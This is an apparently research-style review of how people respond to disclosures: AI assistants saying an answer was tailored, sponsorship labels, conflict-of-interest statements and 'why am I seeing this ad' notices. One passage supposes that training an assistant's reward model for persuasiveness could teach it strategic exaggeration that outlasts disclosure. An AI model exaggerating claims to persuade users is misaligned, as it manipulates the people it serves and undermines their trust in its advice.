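To discount a review correctly, the user needs to know how many others the assistant passed over, and "I chose this review for you" doesn't include that number. The assistant might also have chosen the review because its author drives the same minivan as the user, regardless of whether the review was favorable. Then the user has no reason to discount it, and it may deserve more weight than a random review. Users can therefore be reasonable in taking a tailoring disclosure as a sign of relevance.

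In *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (2026), van Gils, Müller and Prüfer used a game to study a related problem. An interest group knows which of two equally likely situations is real, and sends messages about it to two majority voters and one minority voter. In each situation, the majority and the minority benefit from opposite votes. The interest group has a two-thirds chance of siding with the majority and otherwise sides with the minority, and it can lie freely. Voters earn 90 points for the vote that suits them, 27 for the wrong one and 60 for abstaining, so voting earns more on average than abstaining only if they are more than about 52% sure of their choice.

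If the interest group must send everyone the same message, the minority voter can learn from it. A group on the majority's side wants the majority to know the truth, so it cannot lie to the minority voter without misleading its own allies. With separate messages, it could lie to the minority voter alone, and would do so if that voter believed private messages. Because the group is more likely to be on the majority's side, the model predicts that minority voters will ignore private messages, while majority voters, who probably share the group's interests, will believe theirs. The right response to tailoring therefore depends on who is doing it and on what other people heard.

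The researchers ran the game with 432 participants in Vienna. Their main analysis covers the 144 people who started with private messages from a group whose interests were hidden. Everyone knew the rules, including that different voters could receive different messages. About 40% of the time, minority voters still acted as if their messages were true, although the model predicted they never would.

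This was not necessarily gullibility, because the interest groups were also more honest than the model predicted. About 63% of private messages to minority voters were true, weighted by how often each kind of group occurred. A voter who always believed them would therefore earn about 67 points on average, compared with 60 for abstaining. When the groups had to send a single public message, minority voters' trust rose to about 58%. Voters seem to have given private messages less weight, as the model predicts, but the increase in trust was statistically significant only for messages from groups on the minority's side.

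Van Gils and colleagues also tested disclosure, but they disclosed the group's interests rather than its tailoring. Among majority voters receiving private messages, the disclosure raised trust in groups on their own side from 74% to 91% and lowered trust in groups on the other side from 77% to 42%. A general warning could not have raised trust in some groups while lowering it in others. Still, 42% is far above the zero that the model predicts for a sender with opposed interests.

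Disclosing the sender's interests raised majority voters' average earnings by 9.6 points. Minority voters gained 5.1 points, which was not statistically significant, but they gained 15.7 points when the messages were also public. Disclosure seems to have helped minority voters most when the sender could not tell each group something different.

Real tailoring is more complicated than this game because an assistant usually selects among many true facts instead of choosing whether to lie about one. Its users also don't get dozens of practice rounds with known odds. But telling users only that an answer is tailored gives them neither kind of information that helped these voters. An assistant could supply something like the public message by also showing the answer it would have given without the user's profile.

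### Predictions compared

A two-by-two test would help to distinguish between these accounts, especially if researchers also measured how people interpret the disclosure.

| Account | Trigger | Predicted effect of a tailoring disclosure | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | The reader recognizes tailoring as a tactic | Less persuasion if the tactic seems unfair, but possibly more trust if it seems fair | Readers who consider the tactic unfair respond just like those who consider it fair |
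| Forewarning | The reader expects a challenge to their views and has the time and motivation to think | A general discount, weak unless the notice reveals the aim or position | The disclosure works equally well on distracted readers |
| Reactance | The reader feels that someone is threatening their freedom to choose | A general discount, or a shift away from the advice | Readers who feel no such threat resist just as much |
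| Relevance cue | The reader takes the notice as a sign that the message fits | More persuasion, even from a generic message | The notice adds nothing to a generic message that readers believe is tailored |
| Continued influence | The reader has already absorbed the message | Little or no change, even if the reader accepts the notice | Readers who accept the notice respond to the tailored message as they would to the generic one |
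| Rational discounting | The reader knows the persuader's interests and what it could have said instead | A discount that matches how selective the persuader was | Readers discount equally whether the persuader chose from two messages or two hundred |

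## Do people notice sponsorship labels, and do the labels change what they think?

Much of the evidence on how people react to learning that something is meant to influence them comes from studies of sponsorship disclosures, such as "paid advertisement" above an article or "#ad" under an Instagram post. These experiments usually show people the same content with and without the label, so they estimate how much people discount labeled content in general and cannot isolate a response to tailoring. But they do show how many people notice a disclosure and how much their opinions change as a result.

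### Seeing a label and understanding it

Native advertising is paid content that imitates the articles around it, and a label is often the only sign that someone paid for it. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Wojdynski and Evans. In the first, only 17 of 242 readers (7%) identified a native advertisement as advertising. In the second, the researchers tracked readers' eyes and found that 40% looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom, and 90% when it was in the middle. But only 17% of readers recognized the article as an advertisement, so most who looked at the label must have missed its meaning.

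Vague wording was one reason readers failed to identify the advertisement. In the first experiment, readers were about seven times as likely to identify it when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by".

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, asked 800 American adults to read an online article about mobile banking. Most saw it as a native advertisement for Bank of America, on a page that looked like Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. Only 9% of those who saw the advertisement recognized it as advertising. The rate was 3.4% with the label "partner content", 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" and the sponsor's name. Large type on a red background doubled recognition, from 5.5% to 11.0%. The true rates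 may be somewhat higher, because the researchers first asked whether the page contained any advertising, and some readers may have thought this meant only banners.

Readers who recognized the advertisement rated the publisher as less credible than other readers did (3.93 against 4.46 out of 7). Recognition may have caused the lower ratings, but this is uncertain because the researchers could not randomly assign people to recognize the advertisement. Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognize it. Surprisingly, those who did also felt warmer toward journalism in general (60 against 51 on a 100-point scale). Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot imitation journalism value real journalism more. If so, these readers probably differed from the others before they saw the page, which may also explain part of the gap in credibility.

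Results vary just as widely in other media. Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite an experiment in which 29% of people who saw a labeled advertisement styled as a magazine article could recall the label. In studies of television and film, the figure ranged from 16% to 76%. In a police series, between 8% and 94% of viewers looked at the disclosure, depending on its type. Viewers who were more involved in a program remembered its disclosure less often. People using an AI assistant may likewise remember disclosures less often when they are focused on a task, such as comparing tires.

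Labels seem to work better on social media. *Sponsorvermeldingen door influencers* (Heil, Feher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 55 sources for a group of Dutch regulators. In one study, students recognized sponsored Instagram posts as advertising between 41.8% and 88.1% of the time, depending on the post and its label. They also mistook 17.3% of unsponsored posts for advertising. In another, children watching YouTube videos recognized the advertising 30.3% of the time without a disclosure and between 61.3% and 83.9% with one.

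Heil and colleagues caution that people probably look at posts more carefully in an experiment than when they scroll at home. One study compared a sentence thanking the sponsor at the start of a post with a "#sponsored" hashtag at the end. The sentence led to more recognition when participants viewed the post as they normally would, but not when researchers asked them to pay extra attention.

A label's timing and form matter too. Television viewers recognized advertising equally often whether the label appeared for three seconds or six, but the longer display made them more critical. In online videos, written labels worked better before the content than during or after it. A pictogram in the corner of YouTube videos did not improve recognition, and only 9.1% of viewers identified it correctly. A disclosure would therefore probably work better in an assistant's answer than as an icon beside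 it.

### How far opinions move

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest summary of what sponsorship labels do. It combines 473 estimates from 61 papers and 57 data sets. Each effect is a correlation, which is positive if people who saw a disclosure scored higher than people who did not.

The table converts these correlations into standard deviations. It also shows how often a randomly chosen person who saw a disclosure would score higher than one who did not, where 50% means no effect. The conversions assume equal-sized groups and scores that follow a bell curve.

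| Outcome | Correlation | Difference in standard deviations | Chance of a higher score with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 | 65% |
| Understanding its persuasive intent | 0.257 | 0.53 | 65% |
| Recognizing the brand later | 0.286 | 0.60 | 66% |
| Recalling the brand unaided by its name | 0.104 (not significant) | 0.21 | 56% |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | 0.110 | 0.22 | 56% |
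| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | −0.27 | 43% |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 | 44% |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 | 49% |

Disclosures have a moderate effect on what people know about the content and a small effect on what they think of the brand. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations in the forewarning experiments, and disclosures lower brand attitudes by a little over half that much. They have almost no effect on intentions, the outcome closest to behavior. Disclosures may even help advertisers by making brands more memorable, although the estimate for brand recognition comes from only four data sets.

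Eisend and colleagues used a path model to estimate how much of a label's effect passes through each intermediate step. Recognizing the content as advertising improved people's memory of the brand but had no detectable effect on their attitudes toward it. Understanding that the content was meant to persuade them made people view the brand less favorably, with no detectable effect on memory.

The model also helps to explain why the effect on attitudes is so small. Disclosure has a correlation of 0.257 with understanding, and the estimated total effect of understanding on brand attitude is −0.326. Their product is about −0.08, close to the model's estimate of −0.077 for all the intermediate steps together. Even a substantial gain in understanding would therefore change attitudes only modestly.

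However, the second link may not be causal, because people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to suspect its motives. If it is causal, a tailoring disclosure that reveals only which data an assistant used is less likely to work. A user could recognize that an answer drew on their photos without seeing any attempt to persuade, and in this model attitudes change because people perceive such an attempt.

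The results behind these averages also varied widely between studies. When the disclosure came after the content, its correlation with brand attitude was −0.348, compared with −0.048 at other times. The difference for credibility was even larger (−0.423 against −0.014). People who learn about a sponsor only after reading may feel deceived, or they may have the label fresh in their minds when they give their ratings.

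Wording also mattered. Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent correlated more strongly with understanding that intent (0.449) than other disclosures did (0.203). Those that used the word "advertising" helped people recognize advertising more than others did (0.418 against 0.204), and they didn't reduce credibility on average. Disclosures had almost no effect on recognition among children and adolescents (0.019, compared with 0.300 among adults).

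These comparisons are less reliable than the overall averages because they are between different experiments, and the estimate for disclosures that mention intent is based on just six results. An experiment that varied only the timing or wording might find smaller differences.

### When the label tells people something new

A label can't do much if people already know the information on it. *This Post Is Sponsored* (Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa, 2017) tested Facebook posts with and without the label "Sponsored". Half of the posts came from a celebrity and half from the brand. The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when the celebrity was posting, presumably because readers already understand why a brand promotes its own product.

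When the label led people to recognize the celebrity's post as advertising, they trusted it less and so were less willing to share it. In the political chatbot experiment, by contrast, people learned almost nothing new from the identity label.

The same would apply to tailoring. Someone who has just told an assistant about their children learns little from a notice that the answer took the children into account. The notice is more informative if the assistant used a photo the user had forgotten, or inferred something the user had never told it. A standard notice on every answer would look the same in all these cases, and users might stop reading the notices before they reached one that mattered.

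Familiarity may also be weakening the effect of sponsorship labels. In the studies that Eisend and colleagues combined, the labels' negative effect on brand attitude shrank over the years. A newer meta-analysis, *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), combined 251 papers on influencers, people who build a following on social media and often promote products to it. Sponsorship disclosure had no significant average correlation with consumers' attitudes (−0.01), engagement such as likes and comments (0.01), or intention to buy (0.06).

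The estimate for attitudes comes from 35 samples with 11,048 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.07. The earlier average of −0.108 for brand attitude falls just outside that range. The two are not strictly comparable, because Pan and colleagues covered only influencers and included surveys as well as experiments. Their results also varied widely between studies, so an average of zero could combine cases where disclosure hurt the advertiser with cases where it helped.

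Heil and colleagues report that disclosure does little or no harm to an influencer or brand when followers feel they have a relationship with the influencer and the product suits that influencer. In these cases, disclosure can make a post seem more trustworthy and increase people's intention to buy. They point out that this creates a dilemma for regulators, who do not intend labels to increase sales, least of all sales of scam products. None of the studies Heil and colleagues reviewed measured actual purchases, and Pan and colleagues also had no data on how disclosure affected purchases or sales.

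These conditions could easily arise with an assistant, since many people use the same one every day and tailoring is meant to produce recommendations that seem to fit. If being open about sponsorship can make a well-matched post more trustworthy, being open about tailoring could do the same for a well-matched answer. This is an analogy rather than a finding, and it is imperfect because an assistant's recommendation has to suit the user, while the product in a sponsored post has to suit the influencer.

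### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

In some ways, an assistant resembles a doctor or financial adviser more than a sponsored post. People come across advertisements while doing something else, but they go to an assistant with a question, often because they don't know enough to answer it themselves. The assistant can ask about their circumstances and tailor its advice to them. They may find that advice hard to check and may return many times. The assistant's developer controls both the disclosure and the advice, so it can adjust one in response to the other.

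Human advisers have a conflict of interest when their own interests diverge from their duty to a client. For instance, a doctor may prescribe a drug whose manufacturer funds the doctor's research. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies for dealing with such conflicts include disclosure. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, disclosure works only if clients estimate how much the conflict has influenced the advice and then correct for it. The disclosure must also not cause new problems that clients fail to correct.

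An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that disclosure can backfire. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the guesses were high. When these advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest, they gave more biased advice, and participants did not discount it enough.

A hypothetical example shows how this can leave people worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the client subtracts $1, estimating $23. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28 and the client subtracts $3, estimating $25. The client's estimate is less accurate with disclosure because the adviser exaggerates by $4 more, while the client subtracts only $2 more.

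The experiments on sponsorship labels showed people the same content with and without a label, so they could not have detected any change in what persuaders write when they know readers will see one. A two-by-two test of tailoring has the same weakness if the researchers write the messages before they add the disclosure, because it would show only how readers respond to the notice.

#### Why advisers exaggerate and clients believe them

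Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosure can make advice worse. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers overstate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. The second is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to serve themselves because they have warned the client.

Clients have trouble correcting for the bias partly because they misunderstand it. Cain's dissertation cites research suggesting that most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, though much of the resulting bias is unintentional. So a client who trusts an adviser's honesty may see nothing to correct. Patients are also more likely to believe that drug company gifts influence doctors in general than to believe the gifts influence their own doctor. People may similarly see an AI assistant they use every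 day as less biased than assistants in general.

People find it hard to ignore information even when they want to. In one demonstration of this effect, called anchoring, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then considered whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europce came before or after that year, and guessed the actual date. Their guesses moved toward the year made from their phone number, although they could see that it had nothing to do with Attila. A conflicted adviser's suggestion is even harder to set aside, because it usually contains some real information.

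Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. In experiments published in 2013, Sah and colleagues found that disclosing a conflict of interest often increased this pressure even when it reduced trust. One explanation, from Cain's dissertation, is that people often feel obliged to satisfy someone else's interests, especially when both sides know what those interests are. Once a financial adviser has mentioned a commission, a client who turns down the investment also denies the adviser that money, and may seem to be accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

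This pressure would probably be weaker with an assistant, because the user can ignore its advice in private without disappointing another person. An assistant usually has no commission to disclose, although sponsored answers would change that. A notice that an answer used the user's photos doesn't reveal an interest that the user might feel obliged to satisfy. However, some users feel close to an assistant and might be reluctant to reject advice they can see was tailored to them.

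#### How general is the backfire?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that other laboratory experiments have reached different conclusions about disclosure. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce its harmful effects. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, which is rarely the case with medical advice.

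The voting game in Vienna partly fits their description. Voters there learned directly whether an interest group was on their side, and majority voters earned more as a result. They did not have to work out how a mild or unconscious bias might have shaped an honest adviser's opinion. But Cain is defending earlier work here, and the coin experiment was also artificial, since its advisers had no license to lose and no long-standing clients.

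Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a similar experiment, in which agents told clients about the values of coin jars and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when agents compete for clients. But competition can discipline an adviser only if clients eventually find out how good the advice was. A tire customer might find out within a winter, but someone who asked an assistant about rent control might never find out.

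It is also uncertain whether AI assistants would respond to disclosure as human advisers do. An assistant has no commission to protect, and there is no reason to assume that a warning would make it feel less guilty about exaggerating. But training could produce something like strategic exaggeration. If a developer trained a reward model for persuasiveness, like that of Hackenburg and colleagues, on conversations in which users had seen a disclosure, the model would learn to favor whatever still persuaded them, which might include stronger claims. This could happen without the developer intending it, and an experiment that added a notice to an existing assistant's answers would not detect it.

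## Does telling people why they were shown an ad make it less effective?

Some platforms go further than a sponsorship label and explain why a particular person received an ad. Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this ad?" next to an ad. In an example from Kim, Barasz and John's *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), a user learns that a home theater company's ad appeared because of pages they had liked and ads they had clicked. On many other websites, a small blue triangle called the AdChoices icon marks ads targeted using people's online behavior. Unlike sponsorship labels, these notices disclose something about the recipient, although they usually explain targeting rather than tailoring.

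Many people don't understand these notices. *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* (Oetting) cites a 2015 report that fewer than one in ten people knew what the AdChoices icon meant. *Raise the Curtains* (Samat, Acquisti and Babcock, 2017) cites an earlier study in which 53% of people believed more ads would pop up and 45% thought the icon's tagline was selling advertising space. Experimenters therefore usually place the reason beside the ad. Their experiments show how people respond once they have read the reason, but not how many would look for it on their own.

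### Which uses of data people accept

Kim and colleagues proposed that people's reactions depend on whether an explanation reveals a use of data they consider acceptable. They drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that people make sense of the online world by looking for familiar social patterns. Offline, people have norms about how information should flow as well as who should have it. Someone might tell two friends separately about trying to lose weight but object if one friend told the other. They might also object if a friend openly guessed that they were dieting, even if the guess was right.

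To find out which norms people apply to advertising, the researchers compiled 30 ways of choosing ads, mostly from Google's and Facebook's advertising platforms. They asked 149 people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Facebook should use each one. A factor analysis, which groups items that the same person tends to rate similarly, pointed to two distinctions. People preferred ads based on their activity within Facebook (4.58) to ads based on their activity on other websites (3.05). They also preferred ads based on what they had stated about themselves (4.08) to ads based on what Facebook had inferred (3.11).

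Since the midpoint of the scale is 4, people barely endorsed even the practices they preferred. Who owned a website also had little to do with whether people grouped its data with Facebook's. They grouped data from another company's site with Facebook's own if they had logged in with their Facebook ID, and with outside data if they had logged in some other way. The two distinctions don't cover every practice, and the researchers dropped seven that didn't fit the pattern, including the use of people's Facebook messages.

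### Naming the source of the data

Kim and colleagues then tested whether revealing a less acceptable source would make an ad less effective. In one experiment, 449 people spent at least a minute browsing movie descriptions, either within the survey or on what looked like a separate website. They read that they would see an ad targeted for them, waited five seconds while the software supposedly generated it, and saw an ad for a fictitious online bookstore. Some participants also saw a notice beside the ad that attributed it to the movies they had clicked on "our website" or on "a third-party website", while others saw no notice.

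In another experiment, 348 people filled in a short shopper profile, including their age and education, and later saw an ad for an online art gallery. A notice attributed the ad either to information they had stated or to information the researchers had inferred. Both experiments measured interest in visiting the store and buying from it, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | No reason shown | More acceptable source | Less acceptable source |
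|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore | 3.87 | 3.56 (same website) | 2.83 (another website) |
| Art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (stated) | 2.52 (inferred) |

Compared with showing no reason, naming another website as the source lowered interest by about 0.6 standard deviations, and saying that the ad was based on an inference lowered it by about 0.3. Both effects are much larger than the average effect of sponsorship labels on intentions, which was about 0.05. Naming a more acceptable source made no detectable difference, but it may still have hurt the advertiser, because the results for the bookstore are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.1.

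Lower expectations of the ad do not seem to explain why disclosing less acceptable data sources made ads less effective. When the researchers described the practices to separate groups, people found it less acceptable to use data from another website than from the same website (3.07 against 4.92), but they expected the ads to suit them equally well. The comparison between inferred and stated data showed a similar pattern.

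However, everyone in the bookstore experiment, including the people who saw no notice, had read that the ad was targeted. Participants in the gallery experiment had also read that they would see targeted ads. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of revealing where the data came from, and the fall from 3.87 to 2.83 was not caused by people discovering that an ad was targeted.

The targeting wasn't real either, because everyone in a given experiment saw the same ad, whatever they had clicked or written. In terms of the two-by-two test, Kim and colleagues compared different notices on a generic message. Targeting gave the ad no advantage that a notice could remove, so the drop in interest can only be a general discount.

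Kim and colleagues argue that revealing an unacceptable source of information makes people care more about privacy and less about personalization. They asked participants to rate which mattered more to them on a 10-point scale. In the gallery experiment, people told that the ad was based on an inference about them leaned about 0.7 points further toward privacy than people told that it was based on information they had stated. In a mediation analysis, similar to the path model for sponsorship labels, this shift accounted for 0.17 points of the 0.58-point gap in interest, leaving most of the gap unexplained. The 0.17 points are also uncertain, because people who disliked the ad for another reason may have cited privacy to justify it. The article also reports identical mediation results, including the confidence interval, for the bookstore experiment and a later survey of Facebook users, so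 one of the two is probably a copying error.

### Learning that an ad is targeted at all

Samat and colleagues tested the factor that these experiments held constant. They first asked people six questions about their opinions of targeted advertising, such as whether it would annoy them. Two weeks later, the same people completed a shopping task with everyday products such as light bulbs and water bottles, then evaluated an ad. Half of them first read a notice that began "Our software will customize an advertisement for you" and named the shopping task as the source of the data.

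Overall, the notice had no detectable effect on how much people liked the product or how likely they were to buy it. But among participants who already disliked targeted advertising, at least a third of the total, Samat and colleagues found that those who saw the notice liked the product less (p = 0.045) and said they were less likely to buy it (p = 0.074). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the notice did nothing. Values this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 are weak evidence, especially when a study compares several groups and outcomes. Finding an effect in one group and none in another also doesn't establish that the groups reacted differently.

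Kim and colleagues would predict this lack of an overall effect, because the notice mentioned answers people had just given in the same study. The result also fits the idea that a notice matters less to people who consider the tactic fair. The researchers measured opinions two weeks before the ad, so the ad can't have shaped them.

### When a notice works as a compliment

If people take a targeting notice as a sign that an ad suits them, the notice should make even an untargeted ad more persuasive. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) found this effect in experiments that showed everyone the same ad and varied only what people believed about why they were seeing it. The paper's explanation is that the ad acts as an implied social label. Psychologists have found that calling people charitable after they donate makes them more likely to donate again. Likewise, if people believe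 an advertiser chose an ad because of their behavior, the ad may suggest to them what kind of person they are.

In one experiment, 188 college students spent ten minutes online and then saw an ad for a fictitious restaurant offering "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on demographics such as age and gender, and gave a third group no explanation. The students then rated how likely they were to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* reports average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 4.18 in the browsing group, 3.39 in the demographic group and 3.56 in the group given no explanation.

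Students in the browsing group were also more likely to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. The demographic explanation also told students that the ad was targeted, but it didn't increase their interest in the coupon, presumably because being 20 years old is a poor guide to anyone's taste. Whether a notice makes an ad more effective therefore seems to depend on what it implies about the recipient.

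The other experiments measured more directly how people saw themselves. After seeing an ad for a luxury watch, people who believed it was targeted at them rated their own sophistication at 5.15, compared with 4.36 among those who believed it was untargeted. Prompting people to think about sophistication before the ad had less effect (4.54), so having the idea in mind doesn't fully explain the result. In an experiment with an ad for an environmentally friendly speaker, people who thought the ad was targeted scored higher on a measure of green habits (4.71 against 4.44). The researchers report in The Conversation that these people also became more interested in donating to an environmental charity.

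These effects occurred only when the notice was plausible. In the last experiment, 269 adults saw an ad that associated hot chocolate with either the outdoors or the indoors. People with a strong interest in outdoor products who believed that the outdoor ad was targeted at them rated themselves most outdoorsy (6.32). The same ad did not make people without that interest feel more outdoorsy. When those people saw an ad that did suit them, apparently the indoor version, they rated themselves less outdoorsy if they believed it was targeted (2.23) than if they did not (3.71). An accurate notice can thus strengthen a view that people already have of themselves.

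These results may not contradict the bookstore experiment, in which a notice about browsing on another website reduced interest by about a point, because the comparison groups differed. Students who saw the restaurant ad with no explanation had no reason to think it was targeted, while everyone who saw the bookstore ad already knew that it was. The notices also emphasized different things. The phrase "a third-party website" in the bookstore notice draws attention to where the data came from, and the ad implied nothing flattering about someone who had clicked on a few movies. A notice could plausibly make people feel complimented on their taste and also remind them that someone was watching.

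### Trust and the loyalty sites

Kim and colleagues expected that disclosing an acceptable source of data would help advertisers on websites that people trusted. They first surveyed Facebook users, asking each to open the explanation for the first ad in their feed and classify the data used to target it. An explanation gained a point if it cited activity on Facebook and another if it cited information the user had stated. It lost a point if it cited activity outside Facebook and another if it cited inferences about the user. Among the 414 people in the analysis, each additional point was associated with 0.31 higher interest in the ad, on a scale from 1 to 7. The relationship was stronger among people who trusted Facebook more, and was not detectable among those whose trust was below about 3.6 out of 7.

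However, Facebook had chosen these ads, and ads based on pages someone has liked may simply be better matches. Since everyone read an explanation, the survey also couldn't show whether advertisers do better with an explanation than without one. Even with the explanation open, 23% of participants weren't sure whether Facebook had inferred something about them.

Two field experiments in 2017 compared product suggestions with and without an explanation of why they were shown. They took place on websites where members of loyalty programs, such as a hotel's, exchange points for products. A sidebar suggested products based on each member's behavior. On one site, the researchers changed the sidebar's title for half of the 9,079 users from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". Clicks on the suggested products averaged 0.10 per observation with the longer title and 0.09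 with the shorter one. On the other site, which had 1,862 users, the longer title was "Recommended based on what you've shared with us", and clicks averaged 0.12 with it and 0.08 without it.

These recommendations really were personalized, and disclosure made them more effective. But the experiments didn't include a generic sidebar for comparison, so they can't show whether the longer titles would have helped any list of products or only a well-matched one.

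The margins of error also need checking. The researchers randomly assigned users, but their statistics imply about 279,000 observations on the larger site and 28,000 on the smaller one, or roughly 31 and 15 per user. These were presumably page views. One user's page views are not independent evidence, since someone who never looks at the sidebar will ignore it on all 31 pages. The analysis included each user's identity to allow for this. Yet the standard errors in the article are about the size they would be if every observation came from a different person. For a 10% click rate and about 139,500 observations in each group, that would be

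√(0.1 × 0.9 / 139,500) ≈ 0.0008,

which rounds to the printed 0.001. The figures for the smaller site match in the same way.

If the analysis did treat the observations as independent, its standard errors are too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of observations per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With 31 observations and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2. The increase in clicks on the larger site would still be about five standard errors from zero, so it would be hard to dismiss as chance. Revenue on that site also rose, from 0.16 to 0.22 per observation, but with the larger standard error that difference would no longer be statistically significant. On the smaller site, revenue was lower with the disclosure (0.11 against 0.17), though this could easily have been chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence that disclosure increased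 clicking and poor evidence that it increased buying.

They are also weak evidence about trust. The researchers chose loyalty programs because people generally trust companies whose programs they have joined, and a separate survey supported this (5.99 out of 7, against 5.34 for other companies people had bought from). But they did not test a distrusted site for comparison, and a longer, more specific title might attract clicks on any site. Bleier and Eisenbeiss (2013) provide some indirect support for the role of trust. They found that personalized banners increased clicks and purchases for well-trusted companies and reduced them for little-trusted ones, but they studied personalization itself, not an explanation of it.

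### Giving a reason that fits

Other field experiments have found that mentioning a person's characteristics in an ad can make it less effective. *Don't Take It Personally* (Tsekouras, Frick and Li, 2016) tested Facebook ads for an app that stores loyalty cards. The ads were shown to users who had expressed an interest in a type of store, and some began with a question that hinted that the advertiser knew this, such as "Do you like fashion?" When the rest of the ad described the app as useful, the question cut the share of people clicking from 1.42% to 0.64%. When the ad described the app as fun, the share fell from 0.97% to 0.77%.

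The results cover 127,677 showings of the ads, but the researchers assigned the versions to just 12 cities. For each type of store, a given version ran in only one city, so differences between cities could account for some of the gap. The question was also an unusual disclosure, since it suggested that the advertiser knew something without saying what or how. In a later version of the research, Tsekouras, Li and Frick (2024) added an online experiment. This kind of hint made people more concerned about privacy relative to the benefits of personalization, but clearly explaining why the advertiser had targeted them seemed to offset the harm.

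Telling people why they were shown an ad may make it less effective unless the reason connects their data to the product. UCLA Anderson Review's *Ads Using Personalized Tracking Raised Privacy Concerns. The Substitute Isn’t Problem-Free* describes Facebook experiments by Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (2025). In one, more than 135,000 women saw an ad for a new hard seltzer. A generic version that began "We thought you should be the first to know" had a click rate of 1.39%, compared with 0.86% for a version that added "You're a woman" and described the drink as being for women. In a follow-up with nearly 378,000 users, the ad mentioned nutrients especially relevant to women, and the targeted and generic versions both had a click rate of 0.68%.

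That second result suggests that a relevant reason removed the penalty, but the two campaigns may have differed in other ways, since the generic ad did only half as well in the follow-up as in the original experiment. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each version of an ad, so the versions may have reached different kinds of women. A separate experiment without that problem supports the same interpretation. Nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of a bandage company's advertising. When the company targeted Black consumers because it thought they would like the designs, participants considered this less fair than advertising to everyone (6.24 against 6.99 out of 9). When the reason was that the bandages matched darker skin tones, they considered targeting just as fair as advertising to everyone (7.20 against 7.17).

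Explanations can also work by making an ad feel less intrusive. In *Why am I seeing this?*, Verenkotte and Spann (2023) report an online experiment with 400 participants. Ads that seemed more personalized also seemed more relevant, which made people more willing to click, and more intrusive, which made them less willing. Intrusiveness reduced their willingness more when the ad gave no information about its use of data. But *Personalized Ads*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes a 2024 study by Lee, Moon and Song in which many participants became more resistant to personalized ads once they fully understood how much tracking was involved.

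These findings are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on what people suspected beforehand. Someone who has noticed that an ad seems to be based on their pregnancy may be relieved to learn that the information came from a form they filled in, while someone who had noticed nothing may be alarmed to learn that a store worked out they were pregnant from their purchases. An advertiser that could choose its own wording would therefore have a reason to mention the form and leave out the purchases, even if it had used both.

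Larger experiments could help settle how explanations work in ordinary use. Kapoor and Yang (2024) registered a trial, *The Impact of Conspicuous Ad-Transparency on User Engagement*, to compare prominent explanations with ones that users must click to see. They planned to randomize individual users and cover 1.38 million ad showings, but the registry entry, dated April 2024, contains no results.

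### Avoiding an ad or doubting its claims

Interest in a store, clicks and revenue are useful measures for an advertiser, but they don't show whether a disclosure changed how people judged the ad's claims. A driver who learns that a tire shop tracked them across several websites may refuse to click on its ad, yet still be persuaded by it that all-weather tires are best for long trips, and buy them elsewhere.

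McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* describes Wayne Hoyer's work on the unease people feel when personalization crosses a boundary, which makes them less likely to buy. Because this unease is a response to the company's behavior, people may reject a truthful ad as readily as a misleading one. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) account of the economist Pedro Gardete's research, consumers who feel that a business has used what it knows about them to tailor its ads see this as manipulative and don't believe the ads.

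Researchers could distinguish these reactions by pairing the same notice with ads whose claims are well or poorly supported. If the notice makes people examine the claims more carefully, the poorly supported ad should lose more of its effect. If it only makes them want to avoid the advertiser, both ads should lose about the same amount. Researchers could also ask what people believe about the product, separately from whether they want to buy it from that company. The bookstore and gallery experiments measured only interest in fictitious stores, so they can't show which reaction occurred.

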